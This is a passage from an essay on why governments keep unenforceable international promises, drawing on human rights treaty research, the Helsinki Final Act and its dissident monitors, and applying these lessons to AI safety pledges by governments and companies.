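A court is unlikely to rule on either of these promises. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that even under a binding agreement to cap computing power, great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Franck explained more broadly why states obey rules that nobody enforces. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he argued that a rule exerts a compliance pull when the states it addresses believe that it was made and operates through a proper process.

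In his account, the pull is stronger when a rule is clear about what it requires and has visible signs of authority, such as a formal signing or adoption by a recognised body. It is also stronger when the rule treats like cases alike and fits into a wider system of rules about how states make, interpret and apply their obligations. One of his illustrations of clarity was the continental shelf, the seabed over which a coastal state has special rights. A 1958 treaty extended the shelf as far as the water was shallow enough for the seabed to be exploited, so the limit moved outwards as drilling technology improved. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention replaced this with distances and measurements that another state could check.

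AI pledges vary in the same way. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in the title of a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution. The resolution has an excellent pedigree, because the Assembly adopted it without a vote and it addresses every member state alike. But a government could call almost any AI system it approved trustworthy, and the resolution is only a recommendation, with little connection to rules that could settle a dispute over the word's meaning. A promise to report AI incidents through a named channel is far clearer, provided that "incident" is defined. If one government learned of a serious accident that the other had not reported, it could point to a specific failure. The US-China channel still has no such definition, so the promise specifies where to report but not what.

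It is hard to measure how much a rule influences states. States may obey clear rules mainly because they accept them only for things they already intend to do, which would be another selection effect. A government that signs in bad faith has already shown that the rule has little influence on it. Clarity may matter more for everyone else, because it lets officials who joined later, or a foreign ministry on the other side, recognise a breach without proving what the signer was thinking.

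Precise rules also have drawbacks. Franck called very simple rules "idiot rules" because they can produce absurd results in unforeseen cases. A duty to report every malfunction of an AI system would overwhelm the channel within days, while a list of reportable events would miss some new kinds of accident. Somebody has to decide the borderline cases, and the rule will continue to encourage compliance only if both sides accept those decisions. For the US-China channel, the two governments would presumably decide these cases in their regular dialogue, where either could block an answer.

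## What happened to repression after governments ratified human rights treaties

If a human rights treaty influences the governments that ratify it, they should treat people better afterwards than they otherwise would have. Researchers have looked for that improvement since the late 1990s. They mostly use the annual country reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International, which they convert into scores for torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. The early studies found no improvement, and some found that ratifiers became more repressive. Later studies found improvements in certain kinds of country. Critics have since argued that changes in monitoring, long-term trends or differences in who joins could produce either result, even if the treaties had no effect.

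### The early estimates and the paradox of empty promises

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Hathaway compared 166 countries over about forty years. She found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than similar countries outside it, and several whose members seemed to behave worse. Linda Camp Keith had studied 178 countries from 1976 to 1993 and reported in 1999 that ratifying the civil and political rights covenant made no difference on any of four measures of rights. Chilton and Posner's *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) places both studies in a first phase of research that found either no effect or a harmful one.

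Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui covered 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state's conduct each year from 1, where terror reaches the whole population and leaders accept no limits on it, to 5, where the rule of law is secure and torture is rare. Their main model used 2,058 observations, each covering one country in one year. It estimated each score from the previous year's score, the number of the six core UN treaties the country had ratified, the number of international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to which its citizens belonged, and the country's income, trade, population and level of democracy.

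The coefficient on the number of treaties was -0.069. Because 5 is the best score, the minus sign means that countries with more treaties were more repressive than otherwise similar countries. The model, an ordered probit, treats the five scores as bands on an unobserved, continuous scale of respect for rights. Each extra treaty is associated with a position 0.069 units lower on that scale, while a score one point higher in the previous year is associated with a position 1.46 units higher. The difference associated with ratifying all six treaties is therefore a little more than a quarter as large as the difference associated with one point in the previous year's score.

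For an autocracy with average characteristics and average NGO links, the model's predicted probability of widespread repression (a score of 3) is 28 percent if the country has ratified none of the six treaties and 42 percent if it has ratified all of them. For a democracy, the probabilities are 18 and 30 percent.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also analyzed each treaty separately, using the number of years since ratification. The coefficient for the torture convention was -0.063 a year, so ten years of membership was associated with a shift of 0.63 units towards repression. All six coefficients were negative, although the one for the racial discrimination convention was too small to distinguish from zero.

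Radical decoupling is the claim that a government's conduct can worsen after it ratifies a treaty because ratification protects violators from pressure. In this account, ratifying makes a government look legitimate. The government then sees other members break the same promises without punishment, while outsiders find it harder to press a state that has already agreed to everything they are asking for. As the pressure drops, repression grows.

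Their data cover only the first and last steps, ratification and later repression. They acknowledge that they cannot tell a government that used a treaty as cover from one that was already becoming more violent when it joined. If outsiders don't reward ratifiers with aid, trade or praise, as Nielsen and Simmons found, it is also harder to believe that they criticize a government much less because it ratified, although holding back criticism is easier than giving rewards.

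The negative result is also fragile. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui added year effects, the coefficient shrank from -0.069 to -0.034 and was no longer statistically significant. With year effects, the model compares countries only with others in the same year. Without them, a worldwide change between 1980 and 1998 can be mistaken for an effect of the treaties, because most countries had ratified more of them by 1998. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.024, which leaves a plausible range from about -0.08 to slightly above zero, so the data are consistent with both the original figure and no effect. This version of the model also dropped the previous year's score, so the year effects may not account for all of the difference between the two estimates.

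The result for NGOs also held after the same change. In the main model, the coefficient was +0.0003 for each organisation a country had links to. A thousand extra links therefore corresponded to a shift of 0.3 units towards respect for rights, enough to offset the estimated effect of ratifying about four treaties. The average country had links to 495 organisations, and the best connected had 3,127.

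Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises". A government's own ratification did not help its people, but as more governments ratified, human rights became a standard that few could openly reject. Campaigners could then hold governments to that standard, so the promises were useful collectively.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expected campaigners to have this influence whether or not a country had ratified. They entered treaties and NGO links into the model separately and did not test whether campaigners had more success against governments that had signed. Their result could hold even if a government's signature were of no use to its critics, so it doesn't show that an insincere promise can later bind the government that made it. The causation may also run partly the other way, since a government that represses less is more likely to let its citizens join international organisations.

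### Gains under certain conditions

Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2009, finding that rights improved on average after ratification on several measures covering civil and political rights, women, children and torture. According to Chilton and Posner, seven of the thirteen treaty commitments she examined were associated with better practices. The gains occurred largely in countries that had been neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies throughout the post-war period. She argues that people in stable democracies have little need for the treaties and people in stable autocracies have little chance to use them, while people in between have a reason to demand their rights and some prospect of getting them.

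Governments inclined to comply with a treaty are also inclined to ratify it, so Simmons tried to separate the treaty's effect from that inclination using instrumental variables. This method relies on something that affects whether a country ratifies but has no other connection with how it treats people. One candidate is how hard a country's own procedure makes it to ratify. If one country needs a large majority in parliament and another needs only the president's signature, some of the difference in when they join has nothing to do with their attitude to torture. The researcher can use that part alone to estimate the treaty's effect.

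The instrument may be invalid, because a country that makes its president win over parliament before ratifying may also restrain him in other ways, including in how he uses the police. The procedure would then be connected with repression for reasons other than ratification, and the estimate would be biased. Reinbold (2019), in *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, thinks valid instruments are hard to find and that matching each ratifier with a similar country that didn't ratify is more promising.

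Chilton and Posner list other studies in which ratifying helped where more bodies in the legislature could block the executive, or where the civil service was more capable. Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter, in *Treaties, Tenure and Torture* (2013), found that joining the torture convention improved conduct where leaders were secure in office but made no difference where they were insecure. They reason that insecure leaders will repress as much as they need to in order to survive, while secure leaders have less to fear from protest and so can give more weight to the risk of lawsuits.

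This complicates Hollyer and Rosendorff's account, in which dictators join the convention to show how secure they are. If both pairs of researchers are right, some of the rulers who sign most cynically are also among those with the most room to behave better.

But each added condition gives researchers another chance to find an effect by chance. Chilton and Posner point out that a researcher can choose among several treaties, measures of conduct, groups of countries and statistical models. Some combinations will produce a positive result even if the treaties do nothing, and researchers can usually find a reasonable explanation afterwards.

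### How the choice to join distorts the comparison

Jana von Stein's 2005 article *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* examined an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons had found that countries that accepted the obligation imposed fewer restrictions. Von Stein argued that countries tended to accept it once they were already in a position to comply, and when she allowed for this, most of the apparent effect disappeared. In her view, the rule mainly screened for countries that were ready to comply and constrained them very little. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that an effect remained when they compared signers with closely matched non-signers.

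A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 countries each have 100 cases of torture a year, and a new treaty has no effect on any of them. Forty of the governments are reformers, who will cut torture to 60 cases a year over the next ten years whether or not they join. The other sixty are hardliners, who will stay at 100. A researcher who can't tell the two groups apart compares members with non-members after ten years.

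| Who joins | Average cases among members | Average cases among non-members | What the treaty appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 reformers and 10 hardliners | 70 | 93 | Prevent 23 cases per country |
| 10 reformers and 45 hardliners | 93 | 73 | Add 19 cases per country |

A useless treaty looks like a success if mostly reformers join, and looks as if it protects torturers if hardliners rush in to deflect criticism. Allowing for each country's past record would not help, because all 100 started with the same record and differ only in what they intend to do next.

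Either row could be closer to reality, depending on the treaty. Chilton and Posner cite work by Stephen Chaudoin, Jude Hays and Raymond Hicks, who expect the bias to make treaties look more effective than they are, since the countries most likely to comply are also the most likely to ratify. Chaudoin and colleagues reran published studies with World Trade Organization membership added to each, although it had no theoretical connection with the outcomes being studied. Membership was statistically significant far more often than would be expected by chance. For human rights treaties, the bias could easily go the other way, as in the second row, because past violators were more likely to join, as Hollyer and Rosendorff found.

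Daniel Hill's *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010) matched governments that ratified treaties with governments that did not but had similar observable characteristics. Yonatan Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) also estimated each state's general willingness to make commitments from the treaties it had joined, then compared states that were about equally likely to ratify. Both studies found that women's rights improved after governments joined the women's convention, but neither found that torture declined after governments joined the torture convention.

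Lupu's method is the cleverer response to selection, but it has a weakness in cases of bad faith. It would treat a government that joins every treaty out of conviction as no more committed than one that joins every treaty because it expects no consequences, since both have the same record of joining.

Reinbold's summary of twenty years of studies also shows that results differ by treaty. Analyses of the civil and political rights covenant generally found no effect, those of the women's convention found benefits, and those of the torture convention found harm. Overall, significant harmful effects turned up almost as often as beneficial ones. The results may differ because letting more women into parliament threatens a dictator's rule less than giving up torture does. The harm linked to the torture convention could also be due to which governments join, since Vreeland found that dictatorships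 with legal opposition parties tended both to torture more and to sign.

### Monitors who look harder

All of these studies depend on scores based on written reports, and the people writing the reports may have become stricter. Christopher Fariss, a political scientist, argues that monitors' expectations of governments, which he calls the standard of accountability, have risen. Monitors now have better information, look at more kinds of abuse, and classify as torture some acts that they would once have passed over.

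A hypothetical country ratifies the torture convention in 1990, and its police beat the same number of detainees in 2000 as in 1980. The 1980 human rights report focuses on political killings, of which there were none, and the country scores 4. The 2000 report describes the beatings in detail, and the country scores 3, which indicates worse repression. A researcher comparing the scores will conclude that the country's conduct worsened after ratification, although only the reporting changed.

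Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked whether ratifying the torture convention was related to how much State Department reports said about torture. They drew 15 countries at random, 14 of which had ratified the convention, and counted the words the reports devoted to torture three years before ratification, in the year of ratification and about three years afterwards. They concluded that ratification had no systematic relationship with the length of the reports.

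In their own figures, the section on torture was longer after ratification than before it in 11 of the 14 countries, and its average length rose from about 260 words to about 550. The section grew in all eight countries whose repression score was the same before and after. Zambia's went from 144 words to 1,566 while its score stayed at 3. Without non-ratifiers for comparison, these figures can't show that ratifying attracted the extra attention. The increase fits Fariss's view that monitors were writing more about everyone, but it is hard to square with the idea that ratification was a shield, because at least one foreign government described torture in most of these countries at greater length after they ratified.

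To correct for the change, Fariss combined 13 sources in one statistical model. Some are scores based on the annual reports, and others are records of events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions, which researchers compile and revise long afterwards. He assumed that the standard for recording a massacre stays the same, while the standard behind the report-based scores can shift from year to year. If massacres become rarer but the report-based scores stay flat, the model attributes the difference to stricter monitors and estimates that conduct has improved.

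Using the corrected data, Fariss found in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) that countries that had ratified human rights treaties respected rights more than those that hadn't. The uncorrected data had suggested the reverse. He told Penn State that countries that had ratified the torture convention in particular were doing better than those that hadn't.

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that the improvement came from the assumptions. Because only the records of mass killing have a fixed standard, they largely determine the trend, and the evidence on torture and political imprisonment has little effect on it. When Cingranelli and Filippov kept the records of mass killing but replaced the data on lesser abuses with random numbers, they found a similar improving trend. When they counted every type of abuse equally, the trend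 disappeared.

In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) replied that the dispute was over whether monitors' standards have really changed and whether mass killing belongs to the same underlying process of repression as other abuses. He still answered yes to both, and argued that uncorrected scores will hide real improvements if monitors' standards rise.

Fariss is probably right that monitors became stricter. The second point is harder to accept for the torture convention. A government can stop massacring villagers and go on beating prisoners, or beat more of them because it no longer kills them. If his measure mostly tracks massacres, a positive result for the convention may largely mean that its members commit fewer massacres, which is little evidence that they torture less. His evidence undermines the claim that ratifying makes governments worse, since that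 claim relies on the uncorrected scores, but it gives weaker support to the claim that ratifying makes them better.

### Trends and placebo treaties

Even if conduct has improved, the treaties may not be the cause. Chilton and Posner noticed that the improvement on Fariss's own measure seems to have begun in the 1970s, before the torture convention existed. A country ratifies once and almost never withdraws, so its years as a member come after its years as a non-member. If conduct is improving slowly everywhere, the treaty will appear to have caused the improvement.

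They tested three treaties (the civil and political rights covenant, the women's convention and the torture convention) against six measures of conduct, in seven combinations. When they simply compared country-years with and without ratification, they found a significant improvement in five of the seven. They also ran all seven through five types of model that account for trends over time or for lasting differences between countries. Only 5 of those 35 results were positive and significant at the loose threshold of 10 percent. Chance alone would produce about two such results if the tests were independent.

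They put these five results through a placebo test. They gave each country a random ratification year, keeping the number of ratifications in each year the same, and reran the model 1,000 times for each result. If a real treaty had an effect, its estimate should stand out from the placebo estimates, but four of the five did not. The exception was women's political rights after ratification of the women's convention, and even that estimate was not among the most extreme 5 percent.

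Chilton and Posner present this as an illustration and don't claim to have refuted any particular study. They used few control variables and did not test whether effects appear only in some countries, so their results don't contradict Simmons's finding about countries in transition. A worldwide average could easily hide a gain confined to a third of the world. They also looked for change within a few years of ratification, and they concede that treaties could take longer to work.

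Reinbold shows how much the method can matter. He studied 43 poorer countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1990, the year it took effect. He compared each one with a synthetic control, a mixture of countries that did not join until 1993 or later, weighted to resemble the early joiner in the late 1980s. The weighting let him compare similar cases even though the 21 late joiners were richer on average and vaccinated more of their children.

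Over the first three years, vaccination rates rose about 4 to 5 percent more in the early joiners than in their synthetic counterparts, and the difference remained significant for up to seven years. Infant and under-five deaths fell by one or two more per 1,000 births, but that difference was not statistically significant. The usual regressions showed no consistent effect. The UN's World Summit for Children also took place in 1990. A government eager to impress the summit might have joined the convention at once and also paid for more vaccines, and matching countries on past characteristics would not account for that eagerness.

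### The 2022 synthesis and later work

The largest review of the evidence, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, covered treaties of every kind. The researchers searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties quantitatively, and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis.

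Human rights treaties had no measurable effect, and neither did treaties on the environment, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security, while those on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the convention on the rights of the child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments might sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them, but Nielsen and Simmons found almost no sign of such rewards. Reinbold's vaccination results also contrast with the finding on the children's convention, though the two concern different outcomes.

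Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference, and most human rights treaties rely on these.

Von Stein's question applies to this finding too. Enforcement may work because governments that have joined fear punishment and change their behaviour. It may also work because governments that plan to cheat never join treaties that would punish them, which leaves more sincere members that would have behaved well anyway. Hathaway's argument about the expected burden of joining predicts this second effect. If enforcement changes members' behaviour, it can constrain a government that signed in bad faith, but if it works mainly by keeping such governments out, a treaty with strong enforcement will have few of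 them to constrain.

Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. They think negotiating and signing may themselves change what governments regard as acceptable. Alternatively, governments may sign what they have already decided to do, in which case the measured change would have happened without the treaty.

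Later work has not overturned the main result. *Causal Inference for Peace Research*, an undated project on GitHub, found that human rights treaties generally had no causal effect on the outcomes they were supposed to improve. It found a few effects, but its sensitivity analysis showed that a modest unmeasured difference between countries would often be enough to explain them away.

Schoner's results are more encouraging. She studied complaints that individual victims had made to UN expert committees, which can find that a government has violated a treaty but can't make legally binding decisions. She found that governments' practices can improve when a committee upholds victims' complaints. This doesn't contradict the synthesis, because a complaints procedure can exist without people using it.

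But her evidence covers only governments that accepted the procedure. Of the 173 parties to the civil and political rights covenant, 117 have done so. Dictatorships are probably over-represented among the rest, since few of them accepted the torture convention's optional articles in full.

### Insincere signers inside the averages

Most of these studies compare ratifiers with non-ratifiers, or a country's years before ratification with its years after. Few single out governments that ratified in bad faith. The nearest substitute is autocracies that were already violating the rights in question. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that signing and ratifying had at best a small effect on the conduct of such governments.

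A treaty can have a small average effect but a large effect on a few signers. In the first row of the made-up example, 30 reformers and 10 hardliners joined the treaty, and members averaged 70 cases of torture each. Suppose that campaigners or judges later used the treaty to force two of the hardliners to cut torture from 100 cases to 60. The treaty would have constrained two governments that joined insincerely, but the average among members would fall only from 70 to 68. No study with a few thousand country-years of rough five-point scores could distinguish that drop from ordinary variation. The averages are good evidence that insincere ratification does not usually lead to better conduct, but poor evidence of how often there are exceptions.

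Simmons's result comes closest to identifying the exceptions, but she classifies countries as in transition based on whether their political systems were stable over the whole post-war period. An observer in 1975 could not have known which dictatorships would fall into that group by 2000, so her finding cannot be used at the time of signing to predict which insincere promises will matter. It suggests that they matter more in countries where the government's hold on power later loosens, which the rulers who sign usually don't expect.

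The statistical models also handle that kind of case poorly. Chile returned to elected government in 1990, two years after ratifying the torture convention. Any later fall in torture would show up in a regression mainly as an effect of democracy, which the models measure separately. The convention's estimated effect would include only the remaining improvement, even if the new government had relied on the convention to reform the police.

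The scores measure how much a state represses its people in a given year, so they would miss some of the consequences a signer faces. They do not record whether a former ruler is free to travel, and Pinochet's arrest in Britain changed no country's repression score. They also do not record whether a minister had to defend a policy in court, or whether a government gave up a plan because its own signature made the plan too embarrassing.

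## How campaigners, insiders and voters use a government's own promise

Once a government has published a promise, its critics can quote it. A campaign group can collect cases in which the police broke the promise and send them to newspapers, embassies and the government itself. The government may deny the facts, argue that the promise doesn't cover them, arrest the campaigners or change its conduct. If foreign governments take up the complaint, the signer has to answer critics it can't arrest and whose trade or credit it wants.

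Critics don't need to prove that a government signed in bad faith, because they can compare its conduct with its words. But they can do this only if the promise is public and someone dares to quote it.

### When people think a demand is worth making

Simmons's *Theories of Compliance* (2009) treats the decision to campaign for a right as a calculation, in which the expected gain is the value people place on the right multiplied by their chance of winning it. An example with made-up numbers shows how this works and what ratifying a treaty might add.

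| Type of state | Value of the right, before and after ratification | Chance of winning it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 90, then 100 | 2%, then 2% | 1.8, then 2 |
| Partly democratic state | 60, then 65 | 40%, then 50% | 24, then 32.5 |
| Stable democracy | 5, then 5 | 90%, then 95% | 4.5, then 4.75 |

Simmons expects ratification to bring the largest increase in how much people value success in autocracies, where they may learn for the first time that their own government accepts their claim. But valuing success more makes little difference when the chance of it is 2 percent. The expected gain is highest in partly democratic states, where she found most of the improvement after ratification.

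Ratifying a treaty can improve campaigners' chance of success. Legislators who voted for the treaty have a reputation to protect, and lawyers take an interest because the treaty may count as law. Opposition politicians can join the campaign to embarrass the government, and exporters can join because they fear trouble abroad. In India, the National Commission for Women used the government's 1993 ratification of the women's convention to press for specific programmes.

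Simmons built much of this theory on studies of the US civil rights movement. *Simmons, social mobilization, and the civil rights movement*, a critique in Humanity, raises the concern that her focus on what law achieves obscures the politics that make those achievements possible. The American movement also had independent courts and a free press, which many partly democratic states lack. The formula has no separate term for the punishment that campaigners risk. In Moscow in 1976, a small group quoted a stable autocracy's promise back to it, though they had almost no chance of winning and a good chance of going to prison.

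### The Helsinki Final Act

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted a European conference that would confirm the continent's post-war borders and with them Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe brought together 35 governments from Europe and North America between 1973 and 1975 and produced the Helsinki Final Act. The Act was a political declaration, like the AI summit texts, so no court could enforce it.

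Western European governments had agreed to a conference only if the agenda included human rights and contacts between people, according to Badalassi and Snyder in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*. Brezhnev's negotiators obtained the principles they wanted on frontiers and non-interference in internal affairs. In return they accepted respect for human rights as a principle of equal rank, including a sentence confirming the individual's right "to know and act upon" his rights. They also accepted provisions, known as the third basket, on reuniting families, marriages between citizens of different states, journalists' working conditions and the circulation of newspapers. The governments agreed to meet again to review what each had done.

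Brezhnev was in a hurry, and the historian Vladislav Zubok, in an essay reproduced in Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020), links his concessions to his search for legitimacy at home through international agreements. In 1974, Brezhnev had told the French president that he would answer with a strong "no" if anyone raised cultural contacts in order to "shake our social regime".

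Internal records offer some evidence of what the leadership intended. In December 1975, four months after the signing, the KGB chief Yuri Andropov gave the Politburo a report on dissent, which the National Security Archive's *The Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) summarises. He counted 860 political prisoners and 63,108 people who had received "prophylactic treatment", the KGB's term for warning them off, from 1971 to 1974. He concluded that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents despite the foreign attention. This looks like a commitment made in bad faith, although Zubok writes that Andropov had supported the Final Act and hoped that a new foreign policy would prepare the way for reform at home. Andropov thought Soviet society would need at least a decade to be ready for such openness.

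The Soviet press printed the complete text of the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975, including the humanitarian articles. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, a dissident who later wrote a history of the human rights movement, argues in *Movement for Human Rights* that the government would have taken this unusual step only if the KGB thought the movement was finished.

On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered Alexeyeva and others in the Moscow apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, to found a group that would monitor compliance with the Final Act. A Chronicle of Current Events' *New “Helsinki Group” Association, 1976* (2017) reproduces its aims. The members would collect cases of divided families, forced psychiatric treatment and cruelty to prisoners of conscience. They would also appeal to heads of state to send international commissions to check the facts. They hoped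 the follow-up meetings would take their information into account.

The KGB declared the group illegal three days later. In November it warned the Politburo, accurately, that the members wanted to put pressure on the government by casting doubt on "the sincerity of the USSR's efforts" to carry out the Final Act (Bukovsky Archive, *Goals of Helsinki Groups*, 2018).

The KGB mostly watched the group for some months, then began arresting members. In 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. New members joined as others went to prison, but by the end of 1981 only three were still free, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. One of them was the lawyer Sophia Kalistratova, whom prosecutors charged on 6 September 1982. The main evidence against her was 113 of the group's documents, according to its final statement, *MHG 195, Sept ’82*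 (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2021). Two days after she was charged, the group announced that it was closing.

Charter 77, the Czechoslovak equivalent, could cite law as well as a declaration. Its founders pointed out in January 1977 that their government had just published the two main UN human rights covenants as part of the country's legislation. The police arrested several of the founders, including the playwright Václav Havel.

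The campaigners did better at finding an audience abroad. Western embassies reported on how Communist governments were carrying out the Final Act, and activists in the United States and Western Europe formed support groups. Orlov smuggled an appeal out of his camp to the follow-up meeting in Madrid, according to Time's *Soviet Union Killing the Spirit of Helsinki*. The meetings in Belgrade (1977–78), Madrid (1980–83) and Vienna (1986–89) gave diplomats regular occasions to ask what had happened to people like him. In Belgrade the Soviet delegation kept human rights out of the closing document but could not stop other delegations from raising the subject in their speeches.

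Critics could use the text against Western governments too. The NAACP, the largest US civil rights organisation, cited American participation in the conference to press for changes at home.

### How much of 1989 was due to Helsinki

Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act helped bring down Communism in Eastern Europe by giving scattered opponents a shared and respectable claim and by putting human rights on the agenda of every East-West negotiation. Badalassi and Snyder think many historians now accept some influence of this kind. Even the Russian foreign policy journal *Russia in Global Affairs* concludes that Moscow's initiative ultimately failed, while the humanitarian questions that Soviet leaders had considered secondary became prominent.

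The sceptics have strong evidence from the years before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The CIA concluded that year that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. An article by the Washington think tank CEPA argues that "a template is not the same as a mandate". Dissidents seriously challenged Communist rule only in Poland, and martial law stopped them in December 1981. The Davis Center's *Collapse of a Military Alliance* describes Mark Kramer's explanation that the Warsaw Pact fell apart because Moscow stopped suppressing dissent in Eastern Europe in 1989.

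Thomas can accept this if Helsinki helped to change Moscow's policy, so the dispute is largely about whether it influenced Gorbachev. He told conservative colleagues that real détente with the West required releasing dissidents and opening up Soviet society. The Final Act gave him a ready justification, because his predecessors had signed it and written its principles into the 1977 constitution. But a leader determined to reform can usually find a justification. Zubok and another historian, Gottfried Niedhart, doubt that the Final Act undermined the Communist regimes as much as its admirers claim, and Zubok calls Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history". Zubok also points to China, whose leaders rejected the Helsinki principles and kept power. That comparison is suggestive at most, since China differed from the Soviet Union in many other ways.

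The Final Act did not protect Orlov from prison. The Soviet government released him to the United States in 1986, in a deal that resolved a spy scandal before a summit. In 1990 the Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled his conviction, reasoning that he had criticised particular officials and agencies for "noncompliance with specific points of international agreements on human rights". By then, 12 years after his trial, the leadership no longer wanted such convictions. The judges might have cleared him on other grounds, but the Final Act let them treat his reports as criticism of officials who had broken the state's own commitments.

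### Self-entrapment

*The Power of Human Rights* (1999), by Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, proposed an explanation of why a government that can jail its critics answers them at all. Political scientists call it the spiral model, and it has five phases. In the first, a government represses its people, and groups at home pass information to allies abroad. In the second, it responds to outside criticism by denying that foreigners have any right to complain. In the third, when the criticism becomes damaging, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing a few prisoners or signing a treaty. In the fourth, it accepts the rules as valid and writes them into law, and in the fifth, it follows them out of habit.

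Self-entrapment occurs mainly in the third phase. A minister who says "we do not torture" instead of "this is none of your business" has accepted that torture would be wrong, so critics can argue with him about evidence. Each reply commits him to more details, such as what happened to a particular prisoner or why nobody investigated. Sikkink calls the move from denial to lip service important because it makes some justifications unacceptable.

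A government that ratifies in bad faith takes these steps out of order. In 1982 Guatemala had one of the formal marks of the fourth phase but was behaving as governments do in the first. The Soviet Union made its concession in 1975 and then became more repressive. The model allows for this, since a government can interrupt the process by crushing the domestic groups that supply the information. The International Helsinki Federation, which activists founded in 1982 in response to an appeal by Sakharov, kept up the pressure from abroad, but it could not replace the Moscow group's first-hand reports.

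In his work on constitutional debates, the political theorist Jon Elster described a related effect that he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Someone who argues in public for his own interests has to present them as a matter of principle. He can't then drop the principle whenever it becomes inconvenient without revealing his motives. He also has to avoid a principle that fits his interests too neatly, because the audience would see through it. So he ends up supporting something a little different from what he wanted.

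Holding a government to its own promise works only if the government minds being exposed for breaking it. Brezhnev's government could put the Helsinki principles in its constitution because no Soviet newspaper would print a comparison of those principles with its conduct. But foreign newspapers did print such comparisons, and the government spent years defending its record at conferences it had proposed.

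A treaty can also endanger people by encouraging them to protest, which gives a ruler a reason to repress them. Conrad and Ritter's finding that the torture convention improved conduct only under secure leaders is hard to reconcile with Simmons's theory, since partly democratic states probably have many insecure leaders. Both could be right if the gains in those states came after the insecure leader had fallen. In that case, campaigners might suffer while later citizens benefit.

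### What voters think of a broken treaty

Where people can vote, a government might keep an insincere promise because breaking it would be unpopular. Political scientists call the domestic penalty for backing down from a public commitment an audience cost. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, tested for this cost by asking people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees, even if that made intelligence harder to collect. A random half of each group also read that the torture convention outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it.

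In the US, 67 percent of those who read the extra sentence answered yes, compared with 56 percent of those who did not. In Colombia, the figures were 50 and 37 percent. Outright opposition also fell by about half in both countries, from 13 to 7 percent in the US and from 30 to 16 percent in Colombia.

These are large differences for one sentence to make, but the respondents were students, academics and people at international relations conferences, who probably care more about treaties than most voters do. The sentence also combined two facts, that the law forbids the abuse and that the respondent's own government had accepted that law. The experiment can't show which fact changed people's minds, and only the second concerns a promise. Respondents also didn't hear the government's side, which in a real dispute would be that the treaty doesn't cover these methods or that lives are at stake.

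Learning about a treaty can also make people less willing to comply. Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree found in *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (2020) that telling people in Turkey about international refugee law reduced their support for taking in refugees. Turkey was hosting millions of Syrians at the time, and some respondents may have resented the suggestion that outsiders had a say. A government that wants to escape a promise can encourage that resentment by presenting its own promise as foreign interference.

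### Who could use an AI promise

Simmons's calculation gives a different result for AI safety. People in stable democracies gain little from a civil rights treaty because they already have those rights, but most of them have no protection against a dangerous AI model. A safety promise may therefore be highly valuable where people also have the best chance of enforcing it, which would shift its greatest effect from partly democratic states towards democratic ones.

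The harder problem is finding out about breaches. A man tortured by the police knows it, as does his family, but the people an unsafe model puts at risk may never find out. The evidence usually lies inside the company that built the model. The public can still notice when a signatory fails to publish something it promised to publish.

Campaigners have used an international AI pledge in this way. In August 2025 the British branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, released an open letter in which 60 members of the British parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It had published a short report on the model about three weeks after the release and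 a fuller one later.

The letter followed the Helsinki pattern, in which a group quotes a published promise, the accused party replies, and prominent people repeat the charge. It led Google to defend its compliance instead of dismissing the pledge, which is how self-entrapment begins. But the letter targeted a company, and anyone could see the breach online. Campaigners have much less to quote against governments because the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are so vague.

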